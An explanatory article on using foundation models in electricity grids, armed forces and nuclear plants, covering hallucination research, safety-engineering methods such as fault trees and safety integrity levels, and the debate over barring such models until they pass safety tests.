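# Foundation models in power grids, military systems and nuclear facilities, and the proposals to bar them until they pass safety-engineering tests

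## What foundation models are and when a use is safety-critical

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and used for many different tasks. The main kind is the language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and behind agents, programs that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Electricity companies, armed forces and the nuclear industry have begun to use these models. Much of that work is paperwork, but some of it is close to equipment that can kill people when it goes wrong. A number of safety engineers and campaigners want to bar foundation models from such uses until the models pass the same tests as other equipment there. Whether a particular use is worrying depends on the kind of software and on what happens to its output, and news reports often leave out both.

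### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves chance. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, notes that engineers usually build this randomness in so that the same question does not always produce the same response. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the program always picks the most probable token.

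The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, called pretraining, the developer runs the model on a huge amount of text and adjusts its billions of numerical parameters to make it better at predicting each next word. In later stages, the developer adjusts the model further using worked examples and ratings of its answers.

Pretraining is also why one model can do so many jobs. The model has to learn different patterns to predict the next word of a repair manual, a court ruling or a computer program, and it stores all of them in the same parameters. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which introduced the term "foundation model", cites GPT-3, an early language model that did passably on a wide range of tasks, though nobody had explicitly trained it for many of them. The user sets the task by describing it in ordinary language.

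This breadth leaves engineers without a complete specification. They normally test a component against a written statement of what it must do. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the specification for a component that learns is in effect its set of training examples. When those examples are a large part of the internet, nobody can tell from them which inputs the model is fit to handle. Testing it on a thousand questions about protective relays gives some information about how well it answers relay questions, but very little about how it will handle other things an operator may type.

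### Narrow machine learning and conventional software

Grid companies, armed forces and nuclear plants used computers for prediction and control long before chatbots existed, and reporters now tend to call all of it AI. Specialists sometimes use the term almost as broadly. CISA counts ladder logic, a fixed set of rules that engineers write for industrial controllers and can read line by line, as an AI technique. Under that definition, a plant could truthfully say that AI protects its pumps even if the system uses no machine learning.

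Narrow machine learning sits between such rules and foundation models. A load-forecasting model uses past demand, the weather and the calendar to predict demand in megawatts. An image classifier assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "tank" or "truck". Nobody wrote out the rules for these models either, and they can fail in strange ways. The National Academies reproduce a picture of a school bus that a well-known classifier labelled an ostrich after researchers had altered it too slightly for the eye to notice. But each model's task and the form of its output stay the same from day to day, so a grid company can compare every forecast with the demand that followed.

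*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggests two criteria a regulator could use to distinguish general models from narrow ones: the breadth of their training data and the range of tasks they can be applied to. A model trained only on weather data would be narrow by the first criterion, and one that only generates music would be narrow by the second. The distinction is not always clear, because breadth is hard to define exactly and a company can train a foundation model further on a small dataset for a single job. The resulting model may look narrow to its users but still retain what it learned in its original training.

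Industrial plants have so far mostly used predictive machine learning and language models for different work. CISA sorts plant computing into layers, from the sensors and valves at the bottom to the business network at the top. Predictive machine learning typically runs in the lower layers, where it spots anomalies or predicts when a part will need maintenance. Language models typically run in the business layers, where they use, at most, data exported from the plant. Proposals to move language models into the lower layers are attractive because, as the National Academies acknowledge, a versatile model could help where conditions vary, and its broad knowledge could support the people who work with the machine.

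### Hallucination

The best-known fault of these models is hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or has no support in the model's sources. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Randomness accounts for the differences between the dates but not for the errors. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five openly available models with the temperature at zero. On clearly worded questions, 39% of the attempted answers were still wrong. (About a tenth of the questions referred to answer options that the models never received, so 39% is no general error rate.)

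A better explanation comes from the statistics of training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, start from a simpler task: sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can serve as such a sorter, if one counts as valid every statement to which it gives a probability above a set threshold. They prove that a model fresh from pretraining obeys

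error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray, on the statements above the threshold, from those of the training text. The last two terms are often small. A birthday, for instance, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So where sorting is hard, errors must follow, even if the training text contained none. Sorting is easy where there is a pattern, as in spelling, and hopeless for isolated facts. In a simplified setting the authors show that the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, while it will rarely miss a national capital.

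The trip setting of one relay in one substation seems much more like a person's birthday, which rarely appears in training data, than like a country's capital, which appears often. The theorem covers only the first stage of training, though, and developers can reduce the errors afterwards, for example by letting the model look up the manual. Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem persists because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model tuned to score well will guess. They propose that testers state the penalty for an error in the question. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. The right penalty depends on the use, and they note that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented load limit for a lift.

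Researchers disagree on whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The two positions are closer than they sound because they define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct answer, which would presumably include a refusal, whereas OpenAI counts only false statements and concedes that accuracy will never reach 100%. Refusing also has a drawback in a control room, where someone may need an answer within a minute.

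Current models differ widely in how often they hallucinate. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and the next-best model has a rate of 11%. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so it measures how often the model guesses instead of abstaining, not how often it is wrong overall. No model answered more than 68% of the questions correctly.

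### Hazard, harm and risk

A lift can illustrate how safety engineers' terms fit together. Suppose the plate with the load limit has fallen off an old lift, and the caretaker asks a chatbot for the figure. The true limit is 630 kilograms. The chatbot outputs 1,000, which is a hallucination, and the caretaker has a new plate made with that figure. The wrong plate hurts nobody by itself, but some weeks later twelve people get in, and the car now carries more than its brake can reliably hold. The overloaded car is a hazard, meaning a state of a system that leads to harm in some circumstances. The harm here would be injury to the passengers or damage to the building if the brake slipped. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A sensor that keeps an overloaded car from moving would greatly reduce the risk without making the chatbot any more accurate.

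The lift is safety-critical because its failure can kill or injure people or cause severe damage. The chatbot became part of a safety-critical use when its figure went onto the plate. If the caretaker had asked the same model for a notice about cleaning hours, its faults would have been harmless. Whether a use is safety-critical therefore depends on the system and its setting, and nobody can determine it by examining the model alone. The National Academies list power grid control, reactor control and emergency shutdown, missile guidance, and command and control among the common classes of safety-critical system. They treat safety as a matter of degree and count a system as safe when its risk is below what society will tolerate in that context. People tolerate more risk from a military aircraft, for example, than from the same aircraft in commercial service.

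*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines a hazard as a state that will lead to a loss when it coincides with worst-case conditions around the system. A state can therefore be a hazard even if it is unlikely to cause a loss. A hazard can also arise when every component works as designed, as in an incident described in *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). A US Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile, as planned. The software was designed to substitute another missile whenever the chosen one was badly placed, which apparently nobody involved knew. An antenna was in the dummy missile's way, so the software launched a live missile instead.

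Much of this way of thinking came from Cold War nuclear and missile programmes. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces formal risk analysis to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. In Starr's division of labour, engineers estimate how likely and how severe an accident is, and society decides through its institutions how much risk to accept. Engineers traditionally made these estimates by working out how often each part of a machine would fail and combining the results. This method suited electromechanical equipment. For systems in which the danger lay in how the parts interacted, engineers turned to systems theory, which they first applied, according to Leveson and Thomas, in the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s. The US military still uses a standard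 from this tradition, MIL-STD-882, under which engineers eliminate hazards where they can and minimise the risk from the rest.

In safety engineering, "safety" means protection from physical harm. In discussions of AI, the word also covers privacy, fairness and much else. Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, accuse AI developers of adopting safety engineers' terms while dropping the thresholds that made those terms meaningful.

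### Four degrees of reliance

How much damage a hallucination can do depends on how far people rely on the output. The engineering society SAE grades this reliance for cars, on a scale that the National Academies use as their model case. At level 2, the driver must stay attentive while the car steers and brakes. At level 3, the driver may disengage but must take over on request. At level 4, the car needs no driver within predefined conditions.

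Four degrees of autonomy are enough to describe how foundation models are used. In the first, the model drafts a document, which a person checks before anyone uses it. In the second, it advises an operator, who decides whether to follow the advice. In the third, its decision takes effect unless a person vetoes it. In the fourth, it acts directly on equipment. These examples are invented.

| Degree of reliance | Electricity grid | Armed force | Nuclear plant |
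|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a document | First version of an outage report | Summary of patrol reports for a briefing | Section of a licence application |
| Advising an operator | Suggested switching steps after a line fault | Ranked list of possible targets for a commander | Likely cause of an alarm, with the matching procedure |
| Deciding subject to a human veto | Generation schedule that goes out in ten minutes unless a controller stops it | Interceptor that fires at an incoming missile unless the crew cancels | Power reduction that starts after a countdown unless an operator cancels |
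| Acting directly on equipment | Opening and closing circuit breakers | Steering a drone onto a target without a radio link | Moving control rods |

Drafting and advising are advisory uses, in which a person decides whether to act on the output. The other two are control uses, in which the output takes effect without a person approving it. A use is still control if a person can veto the output, because the decision goes ahead when that person is distracted, whereas advice would have no effect. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and advises plant owners to limit active control without a human in the loop. It says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, the computers and devices that run physical equipment. This guidance is for industrial plants and does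 not cover weapons.

A model that only advises can also cause harm. If it drafts a maintenance procedure with a wrong torque value, a technician who follows the procedure may apply that value weeks later. The less an operator checks the model's advice, the closer the model comes to controlling the equipment. CISA warns that people who rely on AI may miss safety-related information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skill to run the plant by hand.

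The wording of an answer does little to help the operator decide when to check it. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, 75% of the wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answers that did express doubt were wrong 64% of the time, but an operator who acted only on the others would still have acted on a wrong answer 40% of the time. Better systems may do better, since the five models tested were not the strongest available, and the three that can reason at length before answering ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

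## The proposals for a bar, and the case for and against them

Much of the argument for holding foundation models to safety engineers' standards comes from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI. In *Safety Co-Option* (April 2025), Khlaaf and Myers West ask that every safety-critical or military system meet the established limits on risk, with evidence about the particular use and no exemption for foundation models. They do not ask for a ban, but in practice the requirement would keep any model without that evidence out of service.

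Khlaaf and Myers West object mainly that AI companies offer weaker evidence instead. The companies test models on puzzles and general tasks, and probe them for harmful answers. Aviation authorities, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that design, rather than certifying vehicles in general. Khlaaf and Myers West also object to safety claims without numbers. Nobody can check a promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" unless the company says what counts as one and how likely it may be. They accuse the US Defense Department of being similarly loose. Its Task Force Lima was meant to determine how to evaluate foundation models for military use, and it ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

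Khlaaf took the argument to a wider public in 2026. The AI Now Institute summarises her *Nature* op-ed of 22 September, "Why AI companies can't be trusted to self-regulate", as a call for the independent oversight and meaningful penalties that aviation and banking already face. Such rules would bind the companies regardless of how their customers used the models. In *WIRED* on 10 November, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, she warned that using these models to operate nuclear systems would introduce an extremely unsafe system that could cause catastrophic failures. In a *Nature* news article, she called talk of human extinction "fear-mongering" and said she was much more concerned about AI's low accuracy where lives are at stake.

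The idea of a single bar covering power grids, armed forces and nuclear facilities combines separate proposals. These differ in their supporters' reasons, what they cover, who would judge and what would end the prohibition.

### Four kinds of bar

The clearest example of a conditional bar, a prohibition that ends once a system passes a stated test, comes from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body for specialists in how people work with machines. HFES's *The AI Danger In the Making* urges Congress to prohibit AI in critical applications, such as defence, aviation, healthcare, power systems and transport, until each system has passed careful testing and has certain safeguards. The system would have to show its operators what it was doing, what it was about to do and how well it was performing. It would also have to remain accountable to human decision makers and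 resist outside attack. Such a law would also need to name someone to judge the tests. Current language models would have difficulty meeting the requirement to show how well they are performing, since most of the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected expressed no doubt.

A permanent bar on one act is simpler to write than a bar that lifts when a model passes tests. Bills in the US Congress would reserve the decision to launch nuclear weapons for humans. Omar Sultan Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, wants countries to agree first on autonomous weapons that can decide to kill, according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026). Under a rule like this, an inspector only has to establish whether a person made the decision and doesn't have to measure the model's accuracy.

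Not everyone who wants a human in the loop wants a permanent rule. Gary Marcus, in *Code Red for Humanity?*, warns that using "hallucinatory and unreliable" generative AI in weapons without human control could be catastrophic. His objection would weaken if the models became reliable, but someone who believes that no machine should decide to kill would still object.

The AI Now Institute also wants to bar models from drafting licensing documents for nuclear facilities. Its *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* covers both civil and military facilities, and its *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) also discusses the risks of using generative AI in licensing. This is the only one of the proposals aimed at drafting, the lowest degree of reliance. The institute argues that a licence application has to demonstrate that the operator will control the plant's risks throughout its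 life, so a mistake in the application may lead to a fault in the plant. A nuclear regulator could enforce the ban fairly easily because it receives every application. Since the institute bases its argument on the error rates of language models, a large improvement in accuracy would weaken the case for the ban.

The United Arab Emirates government already excludes AI from services where it judges the risk too high. Officials reviewed all government services and found some use of AI acceptable in about 70% of them, Khaleej Times reports. They judged the risk of an error too high in the other 30%, so the government is not considering those services for automation. An agent may renew a passport, for example, but may not make a decision that could affect someone's livelihood. The exclusion is only for now. Al Olama says nobody yet knows the technology's true capabilities, so officials could presumably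 allow agents into a service once they knew more.

Alongside this exclusion, the government wants rapid adoption elsewhere, with agents delivering half of federal services within two years. Because these services are administrative, the 30% figure can't be used to estimate how much of a power company's work should exclude AI. A power company could still use the method, which is to determine how much error a task can tolerate before considering whether to use AI.

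### The argument, premise by premise

The case for a conditional bar has three premises: that whoever deploys a system must show that it is safe, that the public decides how much risk is tolerable, and that existing limits also apply to foundation models. If all three are true, a model should be barred until someone produces evidence that it is safe enough.

Nuclear licensing already requires operators to demonstrate that they control the risks and to take responsibility for them. Some people in the AI industry accept this principle too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for binding regulation modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). The Hindustan Times editorial *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* demands that AI companies provide verifiable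 evidence that their controls are effective.

For most products, though, the law deals with safety largely after harm has occurred. Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, points out in *Slippery slop* that product liability and negligence law already apply to AI companies, and she would add mandatory testing of advanced systems. Under liability law alone, the injured person usually has to go to court and prove the case. That may be good enough for a household product like a kettle, but it is much less use after a reactor accident, when no payment can undo the damage. So the first premise is strong for uses where an accident would be severe and hard to reverse, and weaker for the rest.

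A bar before any major accident would also be historically unusual. As the Los Angeles Times recounts, regulation has almost always come well after a technology's harms became clear. A court in effect outlawed hydraulic mining in California in 1884, after the miners' water jets had devastated the Sacramento Valley. The United States had no federal agency for workplace safety until 1970.

The second premise goes back to Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer who divided the work between engineers and society. Khlaaf and Myers West distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will bear, from a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, which he considered comparable to the ordinary risks of living. Engineers could calculate whether a plant met this limit, but not whether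 the limit was right.

Starr's other example shows why. Many people think it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, although the number of lost days is the same. Someone has to decide how to count those days, which is a question of values. Starr saw it as a sign of autocracy when technical experts settled such questions themselves.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told *Politico* that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. The general claim is hard to dispute, since people accept some deaths from cars and electricity. The Los Angeles Times' columnist replies that Altman should not be the one to strike the balance. Gabriela Ramos, in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, also argues that companies that profit from a product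 should not be the only ones to decide how much risk society accepts. The Emirati exclusion meets her objection, because the government, not a vendor, made the decision, but it would hardly satisfy Starr, since the citizens did not elect that government.

The third premise is the weakest. Khlaaf and Myers West say that foundation models must meet established thresholds, but they also say that society has yet to agree on tolerable risks for AI. Both statements can be true if thresholds are set for functions rather than technologies. If a regulator requires that a reactor's shutdown function fail no more than once in a thousand demands, that limit applies whether engineers build the function from relays, conventional software or a language model. But some of the newer uses have no comparable limit. For example, engineers never specified target recommendation as a machine function, and nobody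 has agreed how often a model that recommends targets to a commander may be wrong.

Khlaaf and Myers West want new bodies for such uses, in which civil society, legislatures and the judiciary would decide how much risk is tolerable. They also want the armed forces to keep their existing standards. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* draws lessons for AI from nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. Regulation in these industries shows how to organise such a decision, but the tolerable error rate for a target list would still have to come from a public debate, which has barely begun.

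### Human error as the standard

Some opponents of strict limits want to judge AI against people, who also make lethal mistakes. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, argued in 2021 that AI could eventually save civilians by identifying targets better than people do. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* reports that he cited an analysis of civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan, in which misidentification accounted for roughly half. If a model would make fewer of these mistakes, barring it would lead to more civilian deaths.

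Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard for judging AI. They argue that traditional risk analysis dealt with systems whose work people could not do, and that AI fails in ways that are unlike human failures and hard to predict. The first argument applies poorly to targeting, which people have always done. The second is stronger, because armies have built their checks around the mistakes of tired, frightened or badly informed people, and an unfamiliar kind of error may get past those checks. If every headquarters uses the same model, they may also all make the same mistake at once, whereas human errors vary from person to person.

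Even so, it would be unreasonable to ignore a fair trial in which a model did better than people under field conditions. Work's figure shows how much room there is for improvement, but it does not measure any model's performance, and in 2021 he was probably thinking of image classifiers, not language models.

### The cost of delay

A bar can also harm people if it keeps out something useful. On the grid, the promised benefit is reliability, as the title of AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* suggests. Starr's approach leaves room for this objection, because under it a society decides how much risk to tolerate by weighing the risks against the benefits. The case for a bar then depends on how large each is.

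Suppose a grid tool would save ten lives a year if it worked and cause 200 deaths a year if it had an undiscovered fault (the figures are invented). Introducing it would save lives on average only if the chance of such a fault were below 10/210, or about 5%, so a bar could be reasonable even if the tool would probably work. If the fault would cause only ten deaths a year, the break-even chance would be 50%, and the bar would be much harder to defend. The objection that a bar delays benefits therefore gets weaker as the worst possible accident gets larger, and is weakest for reactors and nuclear weapons.

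Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, instead propose measures to make infrastructure more resilient while companies adopt AI. They write that AI is already becoming essential to managing the US energy grid. They compare its adoption with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They argue that the measures must come now because correcting mistakes later will be difficult and very expensive.

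This last point also supports the case for a bar. If a model is hard to remove once operators depend on it, the easiest time to demand evidence is before installation. Resilience measures seem the better answer for AI that is already in place, particularly the narrow forecasting tools that grid companies have used for years. *Load-Bearing* deals with AI in general, so it does not show that the grid already depends on foundation models.

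### Rivals who will not wait

Donald Trump put staying ahead of China before the safety warnings and said, "Whoever wins AI wins," as quoted in The Tribune's *TechTonic*. Al Olama favours limits on autonomous weapons but makes a more careful version of the same argument. He told his audience in Dubai that a country that signs an agreement is at a disadvantage if its adversary does not, and he compared the problem to the decades of effort to curb nuclear weapons.

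Khlaaf and Myers West reply that the United States developed its nuclear risk analysis during its arms race with the Soviet Union, and that the resulting standards made its forces stronger. That effect is hard to prove, but the history shows that a country can keep strict standards while it competes. They also argue that an unreliable or insecure model helps the enemy. Commercial models give attackers new ways to compromise a system, such as tampering with the training data. The US Navy's chief information officer has said that such models are "not recommended for operational use cases".

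Neither reply fully answers the objection once a war has begun, when a commander may prefer an imperfect tool today to a certified one in five years. But the objection applies mainly to weapons and intelligence. If China let a language model operate circuit breakers, an American grid company would not be forced to do the same.

### Harmless office work

In *Trump is trusting Big Tech to protect us from AI disasters*, the cybersecurity specialist Michael Adjei opposes a single strict regime for every use of AI because "one-size-fits-all never works" in securing technology. He does not favor self-regulation either, and wants governments to set predictable rules. His objection applies to any bar that names a whole sector. GenAI.mil, the US military's internal AI platform, has about three million military and civilian users, according to The Western Journal, and many of them presumably use it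 for letters, schedules and summaries. A literal ban on AI in "defense" would stop all these uses without making anyone safer.

The obvious answer is to define the bar by use. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves insist that nobody can assess safety in the abstract, and the AI Now Institute asks for "context-specific standards" in its summary of their work. A rule might cover control uses and advice that an operator has to act on within minutes, but not the letters.

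Such a rule is harder to enforce than a sector-wide ban, because a document's use can change after it is written. A summary that an analyst drafts for background may reach an officer who treats it as grounds for an operation. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organisation, wants the armed forces to train people in when to use which kind of AI. Training would help, but it relies on each user to recognise when paperwork becomes safety-critical. A workable rule would probably also require every document drafted by a model to be labelled, and checked again before anyone used it for a new purpose.

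### Whether "until" means "never"

A bar that lifts once a system passes safety tests would be permanent if no system could pass them. There is reason to doubt that any could, because testers can cover only a tiny fraction of the situations that a neural network on the grid may face, according to AI Frontiers. In its example, a controller has passed tests for equipment failures in many kinds of weather. It then fails when a transformer overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as clouds cut the output of renewable energy, because nobody had tested that combination. Thirty conditions that can each be present or absent give more than a billion combinations, and an operator can type far more different sentences than that. When a test finds a fault, the repair is often a patch for that one case, according to the article.

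Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, says that "we cannot safely delegate life-and-death decisions" to systems that people cannot fully understand or verify. If he is right, a conditional bar on such decisions would in effect be permanent. Opponents can also cite Khlaaf and Myers West's concession that agreeing on tolerable risks can take "years or decades". A company waiting for such an agreement could not plan for approval, however good its product.

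Advocates answer that where a function already has a threshold, nobody needs to wait for a new one. They add that if no model can meet the threshold, that is no reason to lower it, since the danger to people near the plant stays the same. The second answer is convincing when the test measures that danger, but less convincing when it prescribes a method. If a standard required engineers to trace every line of a program to a written requirement, no foundation model could comply, even one that never failed in service. The engineers who wrote such a rule would have had good reasons, because reading the program was the best evidence they could get. But a regulator could accept other evidence that a system meets the same limit on failures, such as proof that a simple device will override the model whenever it leaves a safe range.

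## What conventional safety engineering requires

A simple device that acts when something leaves its safe range also illustrates how engineers show that equipment is safe enough. Suppose a gas-fired steam boiler heats a hospital (the figures here are invented). An ordinary controller turns the flame up and down to hold the pressure at 10 bar. If the pressure reaches 12 bar, a separate shutdown system closes two valves in the gas pipe. Above 15 bar, the steel drum that holds the steam may burst.

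Engineers would take this shutdown system through much the same process that *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes for an aircraft autopilot. They would first define the system and its boundary. Here the system is the pressure sensors, a small computer and the two valves, and its environment is the boiler, the ordinary controller, the gas supply and the staff. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that complex systems fail when engineers draw the boundary too narrowly and think only about equipment. A boundary around the computer alone would leave out the technician who can switch the shutdown system off.

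The definition includes the operational design domain, which is the set of stated conditions under which the system should work and for which engineers have assessed it. For the boiler, these might be natural gas, treated water and trained staff. For the same reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

### Four ways to look for hazards

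The obvious hazard is a drum pressure above 15 bar. Engineers have several methods for finding how this could happen and what else could go wrong.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out what would follow. For example, a pressure sensor can freeze at its last reading, and a gas valve can stick open. The boiler has two gas valves on the pipe so that one can still stop the gas if the other sticks open. FMEA would also lead the designers to choose valves that need electricity to stay open, so that a power cut closes them. FMEA is weaker at finding hazards caused by combinations of failures, and it finds few of the hazards that arise when no part has failed.

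Engineers start a fault tree with the event they want to prevent, here gas still flowing after the pressure has reached 12 bar. They ask what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes. They join causes with "or" where one is enough and with "and" where several must coincide. The gas keeps flowing if the sensors miss the high pressure, the computer fails, or both valves stick. Once engineers put a probability on each branch, they can give each component a budget, which is the share of the permitted failures it may cause.

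Neither method helps much with a danger nobody has thought of. To find such dangers, a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) has people who know the plant go through the drawings pipe by pipe and apply guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to whatever flows there. If "no" water flows through the feed pipe, for example, the level in the drum drops and the bare steel overheats and weakens, perhaps while the pressure is still normal. A shutdown system that measures only pressure would then do nothing, so the team asks for a water-level sensor as well.

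Engineers use STPA, the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, to look for dangerous control actions instead of broken parts. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, people included. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if nobody gave it, if it came when it should not, if it came too early or too late, or if it ended too soon. Suppose a computer closes a furnace's gas valves when the pressure is too high and reopens them as soon as it falls below 12 bar. The flame has gone out by then, so unburnt gas fills the hot furnace and explodes, although every part has worked as designed. The valves must therefore stay closed until a technician has aired the furnace and restarts the burner. Engineers would also ask what happens if a technician disables the shutdown system to calibrate a sensor and forgets to switch it back on.

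Safety equipment can create hazards of its own. A needless shutdown in January, for example, would leave the patients without heating. The engineers therefore have to repeat the analysis after adding each protection, until they find no new hazards.

### Setting the tolerable risk

Once engineers know the hazards, they rank them. The US military does this with a matrix in its standard MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). A catastrophic mishap is one that could kill or permanently disable someone. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital, a marginal one could cost someone a day's work or more, and a negligible one would do less than that. (The standard also has limits for financial and environmental damage.)

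| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose the ordinary controller lets the boiler's pressure climb to 12 bar once in ten years. Without the shutdown system, the drum would burst each time, and one burst in ten would kill somebody. That is one fatal accident per 100 years, or roughly a 26% chance over a working life of 30 years. By the example figures in the standard's appendix, a chance of 10% or more is "frequent", so the risk is "high". If the shutdown system cut the rate to one fatal accident per 100,000 years, the chance over 30 years would be about 0.03%, which is "remote", but the risk would still be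 "serious".

The matrix's categories are so broad that a shutdown system 100 times better would leave the boiler's rating unchanged, because "remote" covers probabilities from one in a thousand down to one in a million. The matrix also sets no fixed limit on tolerable risk. The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the responsible official is willing to accept without further measures, and a more senior official must accept more serious risks. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) attribute the looser limits on military systems to a trade-off between protecting against an enemy, which calls for sophisticated technology, and protecting against the system's own faults, which calls for simple, conservative designs.

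In civil life, society is supposed to set the limit on acceptable risk, as Chauncey Starr wanted. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, described how it makes such decisions in a document that grew out of a public inquiry into nuclear safety. The limit varies with the technology. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, people's tolerance for deaths caused by autonomous vehicles has been 100 times lower than for deaths caused by human drivers.

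### From a tolerable risk to a safety integrity level

Suppose the regulator will tolerate one fatal boiler accident per 100,000 years. The shutdown system has to act once in ten years, and one burst in ten is fatal. If *p* is the probability that the system fails when it has to act, then 1/10 × *p* × 1/10 must stay below 1/100,000, so *p* must be below 1/1,000.

The international standard IEC 61508, on electronic safety equipment, turns figures of this kind into four grades called safety integrity levels (SILs). Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the bands:

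| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure when needed | High demand or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The low-demand column is for functions that have to act no more than once a year. The boiler's shutdown function belongs there, and it needs SIL 3 because *p* must be below 10⁻³. The other column is for functions that act more often or continuously. The National Academies give traffic lights as a possible SIL 1 system and an aircraft's electronic flight controls as SIL 4. A SIL applies to a safety function, such as "stop the gas at 12 bar", not to a computer in general.

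### Redundancy and common causes

The designers now have to get *p* below 1/1,000 with parts that are individually much worse. They use redundancy, meaning more parts than the job needs. Three sensors measure the pressure, and the computer closes the valves when at least two read 12 bar or more. A single faulty sensor then can't prevent a shutdown by freezing or cause a needless one by reading too high.

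Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing the pressure, each valve a 2% chance of sticking, and the computer a 0.01% chance of failing. The probability that two or more sensors fail together is about 3 × 0.01², or 0.0003, and the probability that both valves stick is 0.02², or 0.0004. Adding these to the computer's 0.0001 gives a total of 0.0008, which is within the limit.

This calculation holds only if the parts fail independently. The two valves are probably the same model, and the same dirty gas runs through both. If 5% of valve failures are common-cause failures, meaning that the cause affects both valves, the chance that both stick rises to about 0.0014, and the total to about 0.0018, nearly twice the limit. Engineers could fit two different makes of valve, or test the valves more often, since a stuck valve goes unnoticed until someone tries to close it. With a test every three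 months instead of once a year, each valve's average chance of being stuck would fall to about 0.5%, and the total to about 0.0007.

Independence between the shutdown system and the ordinary controller also matters. If they shared a pressure sensor, a single fault could both cause an emergency and disable the protection against it. If the sensor stuck at a low reading, the controller would turn the flame up and the shutdown system would not detect the rising pressure.

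Defence in depth means using several different layers of protection. Suppose the drum also has a spring-loaded relief valve that fails one time in 100. If the valve fails independently of the shutdown system, the hospital still meets the limit even if the shutdown system fails one time in ten. But limescale could block both the valve and the narrow pipe to the sensors, so a careful engineer would not count on the valve for the full hundredfold reduction in risk. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, one requirement for civil aircraft is that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure.

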